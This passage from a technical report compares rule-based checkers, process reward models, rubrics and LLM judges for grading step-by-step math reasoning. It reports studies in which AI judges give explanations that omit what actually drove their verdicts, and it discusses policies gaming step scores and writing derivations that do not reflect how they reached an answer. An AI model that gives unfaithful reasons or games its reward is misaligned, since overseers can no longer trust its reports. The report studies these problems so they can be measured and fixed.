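Song and colleagues also found almost no relation between how accurately a PRM judges steps and how well it chooses among solutions. Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest PRMScore of seven PRMs but was second best at choosing among eight solutions. However, all seven scored within 2.4 points of each other at choosing solutions, so their order may be partly due to chance.

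### Right answers from wrong derivations

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests cases like Solution C, which reaches 27 by luck. (This benchmark is unrelated to the PRIME training method.) The team collected solutions to university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each solution eight times, and the team kept only those on which its verdict varied. Eighteen experts then labelled 2,530 solutions, marking whether the final answer was right and whether the derivation supported it. Among the model responses the team collected to measure how common such cases are, 17% had a right answer but a flawed derivation.

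The first grader in the table, Math-Verify, is a rule-based program that compares final answers. CompassVerifier is a model trained to do the same, and the other graders are general models. The last column gives results on the lucky solutions, if the paper reports them.

| Grader | Right about the final answer | Right about the whole solution | Lucky solutions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 67.7% | 65.9% | – |
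| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8% | 77.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0% | 81.6% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | 88.6% | – |

CompassVerifier's 4.7% is unsurprising, because its developers built it to compare answers. GPT-OSS-120B's result is more worrying, because it judged more than four in five solutions correctly but missed over half of the lucky ones. The benchmark consists of cases on which its judgments had been inconsistent, so it would probably do better on a random sample. The graders judged whole solutions, so these figures are not error rates for single steps.

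### Where rules go wrong

A rule can fail because the program applies its test incorrectly, or because the test does not capture what makes a step right.

A well-built formal checker rarely makes false accepts. A checker is sound if it accepts only steps that have the property it tests for. A sound logic solver accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the formulas it receives, so it makes no false accepts by that standard. Cross-checks of PROOF-R1's solver found no contradictory verdicts, which is consistent with soundness. A sound checker can still make false rejects, for example when it runs out of time on a valid proof.

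Failures of the second kind depend on both the policy and the program. An arithmetic checker's precision as a judge of reasoning is the share of true equations that also belong in the solution. If the policy in the pencil example wrote only solutions like C, that share would fall from four out of five to zero, even though the checker stayed the same.

Most measured error rates for rules concern final answers, where the main difficulty is recognizing the same answer in a different format. Math-Verify misjudged nearly a third of the final answers in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, even though GPT-OSS-120B had already extracted each answer. The models the team tested misjudged 8% to 23%. The paper does not separate false accepts from false rejects. The solutions were chosen for difficulty, so the error rates on ordinary answers are probably lower.

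One of the paper's examples shows a false reject. The problem asks for the area of a circle of radius 2. The solution uses the circumference formula, 2πr, which happens to give the right number, and writes the answer as "4pi". Math-Verify rejects this because the reference answer is "4π". Math-Verify is wrong about the final answer, but the whole-solution score counts the rejection as correct because the derivation is wrong, even though Math-Verify never checked the derivation.

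Format problems may be even more common with intermediate steps, which usually take more forms than final answers, but there is little direct evidence. *Math-Shepherd* provides the closest figure, 75% accuracy for a number-matching rule. The sample was small and the rule was crude, and the paper compared the rule with the labels used to train a PRM, not with the PRM's own verdicts.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

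A rule is precise if it tests a stated property exactly and gives the same result every time, whereas a PRM is precise if most of the steps it accepts on a labelled test set are correct. A PRM's precision can change with the subject, the threshold and the proportion of wrong steps.

The last of these can make a useful grader look worse than no grader at all. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter model judge 1,152 steps from PRM800K. It judged 78.6% of them correctly. But only 11.2% of the steps were wrong, so a program that accepted every step would have judged 88.8% correctly. Precision also depends on the share of steps that are right. If 95% of the medical steps had been right instead of 63%, GPT-5.4's precision would have been about 98.5% instead of 86%, with no change in its judgement.

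Test sets also leave out many of the steps that are hardest to judge. *ProcessBench*, for example, discarded solutions on which its experts could not agree. A PRM's measured accuracy therefore applies mainly to steps that people could label with some confidence.

Direct comparisons between rules and PRMs are rare, partly because fair ones are hard to design. Where a formal checker works, it can supply the correct labels itself. Rahman and Alsharari describe FoVer, a method that trains PRMs on labels from a logic solver and a proof assistant. If the same tools also supplied the test labels, a PRM could at best tie with them. Where the checker can't parse a step, it produces no label to compare, so the result depends on how the developer handles those steps.

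Suppose a set has 80 correct steps and 20 wrong ones. A rule-based checker can read 40% of each group and judges all of those steps correctly. A PRM can read every step and judges 85% of each group correctly.

| Grader | Precision | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, rejecting unread steps | 100% | 40% | 52% |
| Checker, accepting unread steps | 87% | 100% | 88% |
| PRM | 96% | 85% | 85% |

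The checker is much less accurate than the PRM or slightly more accurate, depending on how the steps it can't read are counted. Its verdicts on the steps it can read are the same in both cases.

A developer can also let the checker abstain, and can let a PRM abstain if there is a way to tell when it is likely to be wrong. Ye and colleagues sampled ten critiques of each step and measured how much the verdicts varied. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect verdict, the incorrect one is more uncertain by this measure about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Withholding the PRM's least certain verdicts would therefore remove some of its errors, but it would also discard many correct verdicts and leave some confident mistakes.

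## What happens when correct reasoning takes an unusual path?

Correct reasoning can be unusual in at least four ways, and a grader that handles one may fail on another. The table gives an example of each, using the pencil problem (three boxes of 12, with 9 given away). The two graders are the crude ones from the start of the report: the reference matcher, which accepts only lines that appear in Solution A, and the arithmetic checker.

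| Departure | Example | Reference matcher | Arithmetic checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another valid method | 12 − 9 = 3, then 12 + 12 + 3 = 27 | Rejects both lines | Accepts both lines |
| Merged steps | 3 × 12 − 9 = 27 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Ambiguous wording | 3 × 12 = 36 − 9 = 27 | Rejects | Rejects if it reads the line as one equation |
| Corrected wrong turn | 3 × 12 = 38. No, 3 × 12 = 36. Then 36 − 9 = 27 | Rejects only the first line | Rejects only the first line |

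Many people write running calculations like the third example, although its literal meaning is that 36 equals 27. Both graders are right to reject the first line of the last example, but it is difficult to decide how much credit the rest of the solution should get.

### Checking against a template

The matcher rejects Solution B because it checks each line against a list that covers only one method. R1-VL's key steps have the same limit, because their alternative formats allow for different notation but not different methods.

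Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRubric-R1V*, criticize R1-VL for a related reason. R1-VL's key steps average fewer than three words each, which they say risks "superficial keyword matching". AutoRubric instead uses a rubric for each problem, with an average of 3.5 criteria of about 23 words each. To write the rubrics, they sampled eight solutions per problem from a partly trained policy. If more than three had the right answer, a language model compared those solutions and turned their shared steps into criteria. This produced rubrics for 67% of the training problems. During training, a second language model judges which criteria a solution meets, and the reward combines the share of criteria met with the usual score for the final answer.

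The table shows the average score on six benchmarks of reasoning about images, for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3 |
| Outcome reward only | 53.0 |
| Outcome reward and a judge with one general rubric | 52.6 |
| Outcome reward and a judge with a rubric for each problem | 54.8 |

In a sample of 1,000 problems, the AutoRubric model's reasoning and final answer also disagreed less often, 12.6% of the time compared with 21.8% after outcome-only training. R1-VL scored only 42.4 on the same six benchmarks, but it started from an older model, so its score is little evidence about its reward.

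AutoRubric is much more tolerant of different wording than R1-VL. In one example, the rubric calls two lengths *a* and *b* while the solution uses *x*, and the judge still matches them correctly. AutoRubric isn't clearly more tolerant of unusual methods, because its rubric-writing procedure drops steps that appear in only a few of the correct solutions. Jia and colleagues reason that rare steps are more likely to be spurious or unnecessary. That is plausible on average, but dropping them also removes the distinctive steps of any valid method that the policy seldom uses.

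Suppose most sampled solutions to the pencil problem resemble Solution A, and the rubric becomes "finds the total of 36" and "subtracts 9 from the total". Solution B meets neither criterion. If the answer and the rubric count equally, A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. In a group with three copies of A and one of B, GRPO gives B an advantage of −1.73, the same as the only wrong answer in a group of four would get under an outcome reward.

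Human graders can apply templates too. Under the annotation guidelines in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, a solution earns up to 7 of 10 points for the share of "standard" steps it covers and 3 for the right answer. If the standard steps are those of Solution A, a grader who follows the guidelines literally would give 3 out of 10 to Solution B.

### Oracles can prefer a route

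An oracle recalculates its list of good actions at each position, so it can recognize several routes. Yuan and colleagues also give all tied best moves a reward of +1, to avoid choosing between them arbitrarily.

The Sudoku oracle still rewards one way of solving a puzzle over others. Suppose a cell could hold a 4 or a 7, but no other cell in its row could hold the 7. Many human players would correctly deduce that the 7 goes there. But the oracle gives this deduction a reward of 0 if any other cell has only one possible digit.

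In Sokoban, the oracle rewards only moves on a shortest solution. Other legal moves earn 0, whether they are harmless detours or push a box into a corner where it is stuck for good. The reward therefore can't distinguish an unusual solution from a mistake that makes the puzzle unsolvable. In the customer-service tasks, another language model supplied the reference actions, and Yuan and colleagues say the set of accepted actions may be incomplete.

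### Checking validity instead

A proof checker such as Lean accepts any proof, however unusual, provided every command is valid and the check finishes in time, because it has no list of expected steps. The logic solvers in PROOF-R1 and *Rewarding Novel Deductions* also accept valid conclusions however they are reached.

The common complaint that rules are brittle applies to template checks, which reject unfamiliar methods because they compare a solution with an expected one. Validity checks are also rules, but they don't have this problem. They also handle merged steps well, since a solver can often confirm a conclusion that skips several lines of working.

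The scoring scheme around a validity check can bring back some of the brittleness. PROOF-R1, for instance, gives only 0.3 to a valid conclusion if the policy names the wrong rule of inference. Validity checks also need formal input, so developers use templates for ordinary prose, but templates don't always work there either. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports testing rule-based matching of intermediate values, among other process rewards, with three sizes of model on two datasets. None gave a useful training signal, and the designs that looked plausible were specific to one kind of task. Rewards from a language-model judge also failed, so the problem was not limited to rules.

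### Do process reward models accept unfamiliar methods?

In principle, a PRM should handle new methods better than a template, because it needs no reference solution. If it has learned what makes a step follow from the problem, it should accept Solution B even if no solution in its training data empties one box first, but it might reject Solution B if it has instead learned what correct solutions usually look like.

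Few tests directly measure how PRMs handle rare but valid methods. The closest is the set of alternative correct solutions in *PRMBench*, but a PRM can score well on it just by rarely marking steps as wrong. The solutions also differ from one another but aren't necessarily rare.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic-PRMBench*, provide indirect evidence. They sorted reasoning steps into six patterns and had GPT-4o introduce errors into correct solutions, which gave 2,995 test cases. The table shows how well a PRM and a general reasoning model judged the steps, using the same measure as *PRMBench*, averaged over the types of error in each pattern:

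| Pattern | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition (splitting the problem into parts) | 57 | 65 |
| Regathering (collecting relevant facts) | 59 | 67 |
| Transformation (restating the problem) | 60 | 65 |
| Verification (checking earlier work) | 66 | 75 |
| Deduction (drawing a conclusion) | 71 | 79 |
| Integration (combining conclusions) | 79 | 81 |

Li and colleagues attribute the PRM's uneven scores to its training data, which they think contain many deductions and few decompositions. That may be part of the reason, but they did not report how often each pattern occurs in the data. The general model o3-mini also scores higher on integration than on decomposition, by 16 points compared with the PRM's 22. Some of the difference is therefore probably because errors in splitting up a problem are harder to spot. The benchmark mainly tests whether a PRM notices errors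 in less common kinds of step. A PRM could miss such errors without rejecting any valid step of the same kind.

PRMs tend to be lenient, which may give unusual methods some protection. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, partly because correct steps outnumber wrong ones in their training data. But a PRM that relies on plausibility favours steps that look familiar, so it could still reject a correct step that looks strange.

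### Skipped and merged steps

A solution that merges steps may lose credit even if it follows the expected method exactly. The line "3 × 12 − 9 = 27" doesn't contain 36, so it fails a key-step rule that requires that number. AutoRubric's judge would probably mark it down too, because its prompt allows implicit explanations but requires every calculation to be explicit.

PRMs can learn the same preference from people, since PRM800K's labellers could mark down correct steps that were hard to verify. This standard is reasonable if readers need to be able to check the solution, since a gap can hide a mistake. However, a low score may then reflect poor presentation rather than an error. A developer who wants to score only correctness would have to label such steps differently.

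### Wording that a grader can take two ways

The phrase "let us assume" can express doubt, but it is also a standard way to begin a proof by contradiction. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) includes a solution-checking prompt that lists "let us assume" among the phrases to avoid because they suggest uncertainty. Filtering training data this way could remove sound proofs along with hesitant guesses.

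Geometry has a similar problem. AutoRubric's judge prompt includes an instruction to be strict about names, with the example that ∠OAB = 90° is not the same as ∠OAC = 90°. The two names usually refer to different angles, but if B and C lie on the same ray from A, they refer to the same one, and a judge that applies the instruction mechanically will reject a true statement.

Layout can affect the score too. Many systems start a new step at every blank line, so a policy can change the number of steps without changing its argument. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, a flawless solution split into five paragraphs passes every check 90% of the time, while the same solution split into ten passes 82% of the time.

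A PRM can use context to interpret ambiguous wording correctly, which a simple parser can't do. It is unclear how often PRMs do this, because the main step-level benchmarks don't measure performance on ambiguous wording separately.

### Wrong turns that the solution corrects

Corrected mistakes became much more common with reasoning models, which write a long exploratory trace before their final response. Many PRMs learned from data that stops at the first wrong step or treats everything after it as wrong. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents as a strength its reward model's tendency to drop its score at the first error and keep it low for the wrong steps that follow. This makes sense if the error is never repaired, but if the policy does repair it, a score that stays low would penalize the repair too.

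Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested how much this assumption matters by comparing PRMs with outcome models, which judge a whole solution at once. They trained a scoring version and a critique-writing version of each. In mathematics, the scoring PRM did better overall than the scoring outcome model. Across 14 subjects that included law and health, the two were about equal. The critique-writing outcome model did best overall, while the critique-writing PRM was not competitive.

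Lee and colleagues studied recovery using the 15.3% of *ProcessBench* solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. PRMs were especially bad at recognizing that these answers were right. Moving from a 1.5-billion-parameter to a 7-billion-parameter base model improved the outcome models but made the PRMs worse, perhaps because larger PRMs learn the no-recovery assumption more thoroughly. The outcome models' scores fell sharply when the team replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so these models were not just relying on memorized answers.

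This test is weaker evidence against PRMs than it looks. Lee and colleagues call all of these solutions "aha" cases, but they include lucky answers like Solution C, which corrects nothing. A PRM should reject Solution C, yet the test counts the rejection as a mistake because the final answer is right. Luck may account for many of the cases, since the solutions came from models of 2024 and earlier, which corrected themselves less often than later reasoning models. A fairer test would label recoveries and lucky answers separately.

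Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, looked at long exploratory traces directly. They had several PRMs choose the best 1,000 of 59,000 traces, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on each selection, and compared the results with training on 1,000 examples that people had chosen. The table shows accuracy on contest mathematics (MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond):

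| Who or what chose the training examples | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 71.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| The same PRM, reading only the final responses | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| People | 78.8% | 41.4% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 84.8% | 47.5% |

Math-Shepherd's PRM did slightly worse than random choice. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the difference between messy traces and the polished solutions on which most PRMs train. As evidence, they cite the large Qwen PRM, which selected better when given only the final responses. But the improvement was four of the 500 mathematics problems and three of the 198 science questions, which is too small to confirm their explanation.

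Their own model, ReasonFlux-PRM, learned from traces as well as final responses, and its selection beat the one made by people. In reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 77.2% on MATH500 with ReasonFlux-PRM, compared with 74.8% with a Qwen PRM and 73.6% with outcome rewards alone.

These are good results for long traces, but ReasonFlux-PRM's training labels also favor familiar reasoning. Each step's label combines its similarity in meaning to the final response, its similarity to the previous step, and GPT-4o's rating of its quality. A useful dead end may resemble neither the final response nor the step before it, and Zou and colleagues included the quality score partly to avoid penalizing such steps too much. The label for the whole trace depends on whether another model can solve the problem by following the same strategy, so a good method that this model can't carry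 out would score poorly.

Another option is to change how training uses the scores. In *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), a PRM divides a trace into thoughts. If the final answer is wrong, training penalizes only the thoughts directly responsible for the error, not ideas that the policy explored but did not use. If the answer is right, each correct thought earns a reward and each incorrect one gets an equal penalty, so a policy that corrects itself is still penalized for the mistake but is rewarded for the correction. The rewards and penalties grow with the policy's success rate on the problem, so mistakes are penalized less on problems it can't yet solve reliably.

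### Small error rates add up in long solutions

A grader that usually accepts correct steps can still reject most long solutions. If its false-reject rate is $e$ and its errors are independent, a flawless solution of $T$ steps passes every check with probability

$$P = (1-e)^T.$$

If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts every step of a flawless 50-step solution is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. It therefore rejects at least one step in nearly two-thirds of such solutions.

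| False rejects per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 9% | 39% | 1% | Almost 0% |

The 9% row is realistic for some PRMs. On *Socratic-PRMBench*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 9.2% of correct steps and Math-Shepherd's PRM rejected 26.7%. Those steps come from solutions that contain errors, so the rejection rates may be lower on flawless solutions.

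The calculation applies when one rejected step is enough to fail the whole solution, such as when the grader stops at the first error or uses the lowest step score. A single false rejection does much less harm if training uses the average step score. The calculation also applies to rules, so a parser that misreads 2% of lines is no better than a PRM with the same error rate.

Lee and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. Under their assumptions, a PRM's expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of its score, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's error has a fixed upper limit. This contrast is partly a result of assuming that the random part of an outcome model's error does not grow with length. Their experiments give mixed support. Both kinds of PRM lost accuracy relative to the outcome models as solutions got longer. But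 across subjects, the correlation between average solution length and the PRM's advantage over majority voting was −0.61 for the critique-writing PRM and only −0.06 for the scoring PRM.

The critique-writing PRM also had too few long solutions in its training data. To improve the labels, the team kept a training critique only if its verdicts matched the step labels, which is harder to achieve on a long solution.

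Unusual reasoning also fares better when errors are independent than when they are concentrated in rare methods. Suppose that 90% of correct steps belong to common methods, where a PRM wrongly rejects 1%, and 10% belong to rare methods, where it wrongly rejects 11%. Its overall false-reject rate is still 2%. But a correct 50-step solution passes every check 61% of the time if all its steps use common methods, and 0.3% of the time if they all use rare ones. A benchmark that reports only the average would not reveal this difference.

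A template can be just as biased, but its bias is easier to find. A developer can read R1-VL's key steps for a problem and see that Solution B is missing. To find the same bias in a PRM, the developer would have to collect correct solutions that use common and rare methods, match them for difficulty and length, and compare how often the PRM wrongly rejects each group. The test would also need wrong solutions that use rare methods, to detect a PRM that accepts everything unusual.

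## Can a person see why a step got its score?

Readable code makes a rule's biases easier to find, but it is only part of interpretability. When a score looks wrong, a developer usually has four questions:

- Location: which step lost credit?
- Reason: what made the grader mark that step down?
- Reproduction: would another person who runs the grader on the same step get the same score?
- Correction: can the developer fix the mistake without changing scores that were right?

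The table applies these tests to four kinds of grader. A scalar PRM outputs only a number for each step. The last column covers written criteria that a language model checks.

| Test | Short rule | Scalar PRM | Generative PRM | Rubric applied by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes, if it scores steps separately | Yes | Yes | Only if the model assigns each criterion to a step |
| Reason | Yes, the condition that failed | No | It states one, which may not be the real one | The criterion, but not why the model thinks the step fails it |
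| Reproduction | Yes, with the same version | Yes, with the same weights | Often, but verdicts can vary between runs | Often, but verdicts can vary between runs |
| Correction | Usually | No, retraining can change any score | No, retraining or rewording can change other scores | Partly |

### Why short rules pass, and when rules stop passing

Suppose an arithmetic checker rejects the line "10 / 3 = 3.33". Its log shows the line and the recomputed value, 3.333…, so the developer can see that the checker does not allow rounding. Anyone who runs the same code on that line will get the same verdict. The developer can add a tolerance of 0.01, run the old and new versions on a stored set of solutions, and list every verdict that changed. That list might include "1 / 500 = 0.01", which is wrong but now passes because the error is only 0.008. A tolerance that scales with the size of the number would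 accept the first line and reject the second. Comparing versions this way works only if the developer keeps the old ones and records which version produced each score.

A rule can pass all four tests and still be a poor judge of reasoning, as the arithmetic checker is with Solution C.

Rules become harder to understand as their number grows. With 250 rules, there are 31,125 pairs that might conflict. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026) built lists of about this size for software, mathematics and chemical engineering. A language model wrote the lists by studying solutions with wrong answers. Each item has a keyword, a description of an error in under 25 words, and instructions for recognizing it. To check a new solution, a model picks the relevant keywords, then looks for the errors filed under them. If it finds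 even one, the whole solution counts as wrong.

A person can read a matching item in seconds, but the explanation is much less clear when nothing matches. The solution may be sound, the list may not cover its error, or the model may have picked the wrong keywords and never checked the right item. Long lists also cause false rejects, because every extra item can raise a false alarm. Sanders and colleagues found a strong trade-off between catching wrong solutions and accepting right ones. The lists were still useful in training. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 15.2% on competition mathematics when the judge had a list, compared with 10.5% when the same judge had none. These lists are not strictly rules, because a model applies them, but a fixed program with 250 conditions would be just as hard to review.

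A parser can make even a one-line rule opaque. If the parser extracts only part of a correct equation, a developer who sees only the verdict won't know why the line was marked wrong. Logging the extracted text next to the verdict solves most of this problem. A verdict may also be hard to reproduce, because it may depend on the version of the algebra library or the speed of the computer. Under Kim and Yun's 15-second limit, a slow proof could pass on one machine and time out on another.

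When a rule relies on a model's reference labels, a person can see only part of the reason for a score. R1-VL's log could show that a solution lost credit because it lacks the key step "36", but not why GPT-4 considered 36 necessary. A developer can correct one bad key step without affecting other problems, but would have to review GPT-4's choices problem by problem to find all the bad ones.

### What a scalar PRM shows

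Suppose a scalar PRM gives the four steps of a solution scores of 0.96, 0.93, 0.21 and 0.18. A developer can see from the drop at the third step where to look, which isn't possible with an outcome reward. But the developer can't see whether the cause was a false statement, a gap in the working or an unfamiliar method. The fourth step may be fine in itself and score low only because it builds on the third. If the PRM was trained on Monte Carlo labels, a step's score may be low just because the problem is hard.

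The developer can experiment, for example by writing out the missing working and scoring the step again. If the score rises to 0.9, the missing working probably caused the low score. This takes some effort for each step, and the result may not apply to other steps.

Scalar PRM scores are easy to reproduce because the models don't sample any text. The same weights and input give the same score, apart from tiny numerical differences between computers. The models' main weakness is that a wrong score is hard to correct. There is no line of code to edit, and retraining on a relabelled step changes weights that affect every other score. A stored test set will reveal these side effects only on the steps it contains.

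### Do written critiques explain the verdict?

Khalifa and colleagues argue that a written critique shows the verifier's reasoning. In one of their examples, ThinkPRM checks a claim that cutting a small cube from the corner of a block leaves its surface area unchanged. According to the critique, the cut removes three faces and exposes three new ones of the same size. A reader can confirm this without trusting the model, which is an advantage over a bare score.

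But a good argument for a verdict may not be what caused the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects exactly the features of the text that determined the judge's decision. It calls the systematic production of persuasive but unfaithful explanations "rationalization bias". Nobody can directly observe which features determined a decision, so the paper instead proposes keeping the text fixed, changing something irrelevant such as a label, and checking whether the verdict or the explanation changes.

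*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind on six models acting as judges. Each judge chose the better of two answers and gave a short reason. In one experiment, the prompt dated one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950, and the researchers then swapped the dates. The table shows how much the swap changed the share of cases in which the judge chose the first answer, and how often its reasons mentioned the dates.

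| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Dates mentioned | Creative writing: shift | Dates mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

The largest shift was 71 points, for Claude 3 Haiku on creative writing. The reasons it gave never mentioned the dates, so someone who read only those reasons could not have known that the dates mattered. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the dates on factual questions, but their verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points.

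These results show that a judge's explanation can omit a major influence, but they may exaggerate the problem for generative PRMs. The judges were older models that compared whole answers. They also had to state their choice before their reasons, so the reasons may have come too late to affect the choice. A generative PRM writes its critique first, so the critique can influence the verdict, but it may still omit other influences.

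Critiques can also make verdicts harder to reproduce. Khalifa and colleagues found that prompted judges are sensitive to small changes in wording, so a developer who rewords the instructions to fix one mistake may change verdicts elsewhere. Many outputs contained no usable verdict because the model did not follow the required format or ran out of space. Longer critiques were not more reliable. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, accurate critiques were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones were especially common at 7,000 to 8,000. Fine-tuning on 1,000 critiques greatly reduced the number of unusable outputs for most models, but the number rose slightly for the largest, QwQ-32B-Preview.

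### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how well judges' reasons match those of human experts. They started with pairs of responses for which experts had chosen the better one and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, usually four or five. The judge being tested then listed five reasons and gave its verdict, and another model matched its reasons to the experts' points. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague remark couldn't earn credit several times. The measure, called rationale consistency, is

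$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $H_k$ is the number of expert points for pair $k$, and $S_k$ is the total match score, with up to 1 for each point.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose the same response as the experts. The reasons o3 gave covered three of the experts' four points, including that the other response broke the length limit and never named the product. None of the four points appeared in the reasons from o3-mini, which praised the winning response for its emoji and for a heading describing the ads as under 100 characters, without checking their length.

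Among 19 models, the best scored only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its aims. Here it means only that a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

Training made the problem worse when it rewarded only the verdict. The team trained judges with GRPO in two ways. One reward depended on the verdict alone, and the other multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, so a judge needed both to be right. The table gives rationale consistency on general tasks, which resembled the training data, and on creative writing, which tested transfer:

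| Training | General tasks | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Reward for verdicts | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

With the verdict-only reward, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, it fell to almost zero. The combined reward also improved verdicts, with a 14-billion-parameter judge averaging 82.9% on two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% for the verdict-only version. But rewarding only the reasons led the judge to give verdicts that contradicted them. This is strong evidence that better explanations don't automatically determine the verdict.

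Rationale consistency measures how well a judge's reasons agree with people's, which is different from faithfulness. A judge could score lower for giving a valid reason that the experts overlooked. It could also learn to list the points experts usually make while basing its verdict on something else. The study compared whole responses, so its numbers don't directly apply to step scores.

### Attaching a criterion to each step

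A rubric falls between a rule and a learned reward model, because people can read and edit its criteria but a model applies them. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ties each criterion to a particular step. To write the rubrics, GPT-5 solved each problem several times and compared its right and wrong solutions. Each rubric lists expected steps, and may also list common mistakes and especially good ideas. During training, a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, decides whether each item applies to a solution and which step it belongs to.

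In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). The rubric has three expected steps: multiply the equations to get 12, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and conclude that the answer is 10. These steps split 0.8 equally, so each is worth about 0.27. The rubric also has a penalty of 1.0 for leaving out the 2. If a policy makes this mistake in its second step, a person can see which step was penalized, by how much and under which criterion.

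The training signal is harder to interpret than this raw score. The program compares each step's score with the scores of steps that have the same number in other solutions, then adds the result to the outcome advantage. In the pencil problem, it would compare A's first step (3 × 12 = 36) with B's (12 − 9 = 3), although they serve different purposes. The same raw score can therefore become positive or negative credit, depending on how the corresponding steps in the other solutions scored.

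The judge's verdicts were stable but not always right. When Xie and colleagues ran it ten times on the same ten solutions, its decisions were consistent 98.3% of the time on whether an item applied and 99.7% on the step. On a separate set of 664 items that two of the authors labelled by hand, its decisions matched theirs 89.3% of the time on whether an item applied and 80.7% on the step. A person who uses the judge's verdicts to choose which step to check will therefore sometimes check the wrong one, and running the judge again will rarely reveal the mistake.

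A rubric is easier to correct than a PRM because editing one problem's rubric doesn't affect other problems. An edit can still change the scores of other steps in the same problem. Adding a fourth expected step would cut the value of each from 0.27 to 0.20, and the judge reads the whole rubric at once, so new wording could change its other decisions.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of policy. The two rubric methods used the same rubrics and judge.

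| Training | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Outcome reward (DAPO) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| One rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Rubric scores for separate steps | 72.5% | 75.8% |

The gain over the single rubric score was 3.6 points for the smaller policy and 2.8 for the larger one. The smaller policy still reached 71.0% when a 4-billion-parameter model replaced the judge. Training can tolerate some wrong verdicts because it averages over many, but a person trying to understand one score needs the verdict behind it to be right.

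Step scores also reduced repetition. On AIME problems, 26.5% of the smaller policy's responses got stuck repeating or correcting themselves, compared with 48.1% under the single rubric score. Xie and colleagues blame the single score, but it can't be the only cause, because the rate was already 56.8% before training. The single score did increase self-correction, raising the average number of self-correction phrases per response from 0.9 to 25.4.

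### How a survey ranks the graders

In their survey of PRMs, Zheng and colleagues compare rules, outcome reward models and PRMs on cost, level of detail, resistance to gaming, generalization, interpretability and range of uses. They rate rules the most transparent because the logic is explicit. PRMs come second because they can locate errors, and outcome models come last.

This ranking is plausible, but it reflects the authors' judgement. They did not test whether people could find, explain or fix a grader's mistakes. They favour PRMs mainly because step scores show where an error is. They also count the written justifications of generative PRMs as a gain in transparency, without asking whether these give the real reasons for the scores. They give rules a single rating, which covers both a ten-line arithmetic checker and a program with hundreds of conditions.

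The survey's evidence on gaming is indirect too. Zheng and colleagues found that token lengths in PRM800K had a standard deviation of 71.7 for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions. They conclude that step scores are noisier and that a policy could exploit them by writing long, empty steps. But variation in length doesn't show that a PRM rewards length, and the policy that wrote those solutions wasn't being trained against a PRM.

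### A readable grader and truthful reasoning

A grader that passes all four tests shows why a written step earned its score, but not how the policy reached its answer. Suppose a policy has memorized that the answer to the pencil problem is 27. It can still write out Solution A, and any competent grader will accept both lines because they are correct, even though the policy didn't use them to find the answer.

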